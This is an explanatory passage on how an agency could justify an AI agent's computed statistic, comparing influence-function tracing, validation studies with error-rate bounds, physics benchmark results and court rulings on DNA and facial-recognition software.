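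### What this could tell the committee member

The committee member would learn almost nothing about the 18.4% from an influence function, because the agent calculated it from confidential records that were not in the model's training data. The most influential documents would probably be programming lessons and articles about percentage changes. These would not show which register the agent used or which cases it counted, and the formula is already in the log.

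The method comes closer to explaining why the agent used the mean. A researcher with access to the model could compare each training document's influence on the word "mean" in the agent's code with its influence on "median". This might turn up thousands of tutorials that use the mean, each with a tiny effect. The agency couldn't do much with that list, but it could put the definition it wants into the agent's instructions.

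Training data matter more when a model recalls a number. Suppose the agent had written from memory that the 2024 mean was 48.7 days, when the agency's table gives 50.0. The table alone shows that the number is wrong. Tracing the number might show that the model had learned a provisional figure from an old press release, in which case it might also recall other provisional figures. But if 50 websites had copied the release, removing any one copy would change little, so each might get a low score. An investigator would have to estimate the effect of removing the whole group.

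A challenger may also suspect contamination, meaning that the questions used to test a model were in its training data. The model could then do well by remembering the answers. A text search can find exact copies, but Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that it can miss reworded questions, which can still improve a model's score. An influence function might find some of these reworded questions. Finding none would not rule out contamination, because influence functions miss many relevant documents even when researchers know they are there.

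One question under the draft note to Rule 707 is whether the training data represented the population in the case. Answering it mainly requires counting what the data contain. A list of the training examples that most influenced a particular answer can't replace that count, but it can show whether the answer depended heavily on an unrepresentative part of the data.

The method would be most useful if the agency fine-tuned a small open model to label closing notes as "withdrawn" or "decided". If the model kept labelling "applicant moved abroad" as a decision, the agency could run MAGIC on its fine-tuning data and might find that the mistake came mostly from 30 notes that one clerk had labelled wrongly. It could then correct those labels, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappeared, which would be much stronger evidence than the influence scores alone.

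### Who can run it

Influence functions need the model's parameters as well as its training data, and the FRC notes that audit firms usually can't obtain the training data. An outsider's options depend on what the developer has released.

| Type of model | What outsiders have | What they can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model behind a paid service | Neither the parameters nor the training data | Nothing |
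| Open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen | The finished parameters | The effects of their own fine-tuning data |
| Fully open model, such as OLMo | The parameters and the training data | Text matches, and influence estimates if they can afford them |

Even with full access, the computation required limits the search. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the training data for a single question takes about as much computation as training the model.

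The developer of a commercial model could run the analysis for the agency, as researchers at Anthropic and Cohere have done for their own studies. But the committee member would then have to trust the developer's choice of method and documents to search, and could not repeat the work.

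## Offering a measured error rate in place of an explanation

A nurse can rely on a digital thermometer without knowing how its circuits turn heat into a number, because the manufacturer has compared its readings with known temperatures. The benefits agency could defend its agent in the same way. If the agent has answered hundreds of similar questions correctly, the committee member arguably has good reason to trust the 18.4% without an account of how the model produced it. Draft Rule 707 allows for this argument by accepting validation studies. Audit firms already certify tools by testing them.

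A test score has an advantage over an agent's own explanation because it depends on what the agent does, not on what it writes about itself. But someone has to run the test, and long use is not a substitute. In June 2026, New Jersey's highest court considered in *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026) whether a trial judge should have held a hearing on fingerprint evidence. According to Criminal Legal News, the court ruled that a century of judicial acceptance was not enough, partly because the older federal rulings that prosecutors cited came before researchers had measured examiners' error rates.

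The main objection is that a low average error rate doesn't show that this number is right. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, a rate of 2%. If 16 of those mistakes are among the 100 questions that compare two years, the error rate for comparisons like the 18.4% figure is 16%. The committee member may also know something about this case that isn't reflected in the average, such as that the agent first answered 7.3%. An error rate also counts a wrong last digit the same as a thousandfold overstatement.

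### Running a validation study

The agency could test its agent as follows.

1. Decide what counts as an error. If a question asks how long decisions took, is an answer that includes withdrawn cases wrong? The agency also has to decide how to count a refusal to answer.
2. Draw questions at random from those that staff have really asked. Questions that officials make up for the test will probably be clearer than real ones.
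3. Have two analysts work out each answer from the register, without seeing the agent's answer or each other's. They then resolve their differences to produce an answer key.
4. Put each question to the agent in a new conversation, using the model version, instructions and tools that staff use.
5. Count the errors and calculate how high the true error rate could be.

The last step is necessary because an agent that makes no errors in 300 tests may still make them occasionally. If its true error rate is p, it has a probability of 1 − p of getting one question right and (1 − p)³⁰⁰ of getting all 300 right. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%:

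(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

When an agent makes no errors on a test, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. An agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

| Questions | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
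|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |

These limits are one-sided, so they show only how high the rate could be. They also assume that the tests are independent. If the agency asked about processing times in 300 slightly different ways, one misunderstanding could produce 300 errors, and one lucky choice could produce none.

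### One wrong answer in 50

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, supplied by specialists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right.

One error in 50 is 2%. To find the upper limit, add the probability of no errors to the probability of exactly one:

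(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.05, so p = 9.1%.

The score is nearly perfect, but 50 problems are too few to rule out an error rate of one in 11 or 12. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once with each set of tools, and they warn that another run could give different answers.

Astra's score was too low at first because the answer key contained mistakes. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected their solutions, all of those answers turned out to be right.

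A faulty answer key can also make an agent look better. If the key and the agent contain the same mistake, the answer is marked right and nobody has a reason to recheck it. This could happen in the physics test, since some specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems. The agency's analysts should therefore recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well as all those marked wrong.

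Two of the physics questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted each convention the agents had chosen. The agency could similarly accept both the mean and the median for "took longer", but the error rate would then not cover the choice between them.

The test also shows that one mistake can lead to several wrong answers when questions aren't independent. Another agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. The main reason for the difference was a sign error that it made early in a group of linked problems and carried through the rest.

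### When an error rate carries over

An error rate measured on one set of questions may be a poor guide to another. In *Physics* (2025), a test of university-level problems whose results now include newer models, GPT-6 Astra got 9.6% of 602 questions wrong. Its error rate was 5.9% in atomic physics and 19.6% in optics. The model did worse on these university problems than on research problems, but the tests use different questions and marking, and Chandra and colleagues cite evidence that some physics tests contain marking errors.

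For an error rate to apply to the 18.4%, the tested tasks should resemble the agency's question. An update can make the test less relevant even if it improves the agent. Once the agent can forecast caseloads or search a mailbox, staff will start asking questions that the test didn't cover.

The data should be similar too. An agent that handled the 2024 register well might fail in 2025 if a new regional office records withdrawals under a different code. It might also choose the wrong table if an update connects it to a second one with similar column names.

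The agency also has to test the same model version, with the same tools, that it uses in its work. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, Astra made four errors instead of one. They consider changes of this size well within the uncertainty of a single run. With only 50 questions, they couldn't tell whether removing the tool had quadrupled the error rate or made no difference. If the supplier updated the agent every month and the agency wanted 300 checked answers for each version, its analysts would have to check 3,600 answers a year.

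Someone other than the developer should choose the questions and mark the answers, because a developer can pick easy questions or publish only the best run. But independent testing takes time, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the results come out. Outside testers also need new questions for new models. Chandra and colleagues have published their problems and expect solutions to some of them to appear, so future models may learn those solutions in training.

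### Validation studies or source code: the DNA dispute

Courts have argued for more than a decade over whether testing is enough for DNA-matching software. Crime laboratories use the software when a sample contains very little DNA or DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead. In casework, nobody has a known correct ratio to check the result against.

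In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case, the defence wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked the defendant to a revolver and a ski mask. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that sells TrueAllele, said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He and the prosecution argued that validation studies made reviewing the code unnecessary. A Pennsylvania court had accepted the same argument in 2012, reasoning that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code.

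New Jersey's Appellate Division disagreed and ordered access to the code under a protective order that would keep it confidential. Of the 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. The technology group Upturn told the court that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every study cited. The court also found that none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the intended method.

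New York City's own program, FST, gave the court a reason to worry about this. FST had passed validation studies, and prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases. When outsiders obtained the code, they found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user.

The Appellate Division held that defendants can see the code of novel software like TrueAllele if they show a particular need for it, so that they can challenge the software's reliability at a hearing. The court did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

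The argument for relying on tests did better in another New Jersey murder case. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) admitted evidence from STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. Prosecutors had argued in their brief that the volume of testing on samples with known contributors was enough to show that STRmix was reliable. In the FBI's study, STRmix wrongly supported including a non-contributor 0.1% of the time and excluding a true contributor 6.1% of the time. Another study found false inclusions in 1.35% of tests overall and 2.76% of tests on four-person mixtures, so the rate depended on how difficult the samples were.

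The defence called every such result an error. Lemieux rejected that definition because two people can share enough DNA features by chance for the software to correctly indicate a similarity. The benefits agency would have a similar argument over its own error rate if it hadn't defined an error in advance.

The two rulings conflict on how people have found faults in STRmix. Lemieux found that tests on known samples had revealed every coding error so far. In Pickett's case, a defence expert said he had found problems in the code that he couldn't have learned about otherwise. After that ruling, STRmix (2021) objected that the briefs contained some incorrect information about its software.

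STRmix's calculations are also easier to inspect than a language model's. A witness told Lemieux that its output "writes out every step in every calculation", and a Californian analyst found three coding errors by working through those steps by hand. Lemieux also accepted a 2016 study as support for later versions to the extent that the program still worked in the same way. Customers of a commercial language model usually cannot check whether it still works in the same way after an update.

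### A valid method and a proper use of it

Lemieux considered separately whether STRmix was reliable in general, whether each laboratory had set it up and tested it properly, and whether analysts had applied it properly to the samples in the case. A method can be reliable in general and still be unsuitable for a particular sample.

In United States v. Ortiz, a 2024 federal case that Lemieux discusses, Ortiz accepted that STRmix was reliable in general but objected to its use on DNA from a handgun. The DNA probably came from six people, though the analyst's best estimate was five, with six not ruled out. The court held that STRmix could be used only on samples with up to five contributors, and excluded the evidence. A low error rate on simpler mixtures wasn't enough to make it admissible.

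New Jersey's highest court extended this concern to facial recognition in June 2026. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), police had run two searches. One ranked Miles eighth among ten possible matches, while the other put five pictures of him in the first five places. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police had used and how. It postponed a decision on the request for source code until the parties had developed a fuller record. An average error rate for the software would not explain why the two lists differed.

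Nor would 300 correct answers show that the benefits agency's agent handled withdrawals properly on 15 January.

### One figure or thousands

Rerunning the saved code for the 18.4% and reading the query takes minutes, so an error rate is a poor substitute for that check. If the agency replied only that its agent is right 98% of the time, the committee member would still not know whether this answer was among the other 2%.

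The balance changes if the agent produces 5,000 figures a year for local offices. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take 1,250 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 75 hours. If the analysts found three errors in the sample, they would estimate that about 50 of the year's figures were wrong, with an upper limit of about 130.

Sampling finished work also avoids some of the problems with a separate validation study, because the sample contains the agency's real tasks and data. The analysts should spread the checks over the year and keep separate counts for each version of the agent. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, a random check of 30 later figures would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Figures that determine a budget or a person's benefits need individual checks, even if the error rate in the sample is low.

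The agency should still save the query and data behind each of the 5,000 figures. If a local office challenges one, an analyst can then spend 15 minutes checking it instead of sending the office an average.
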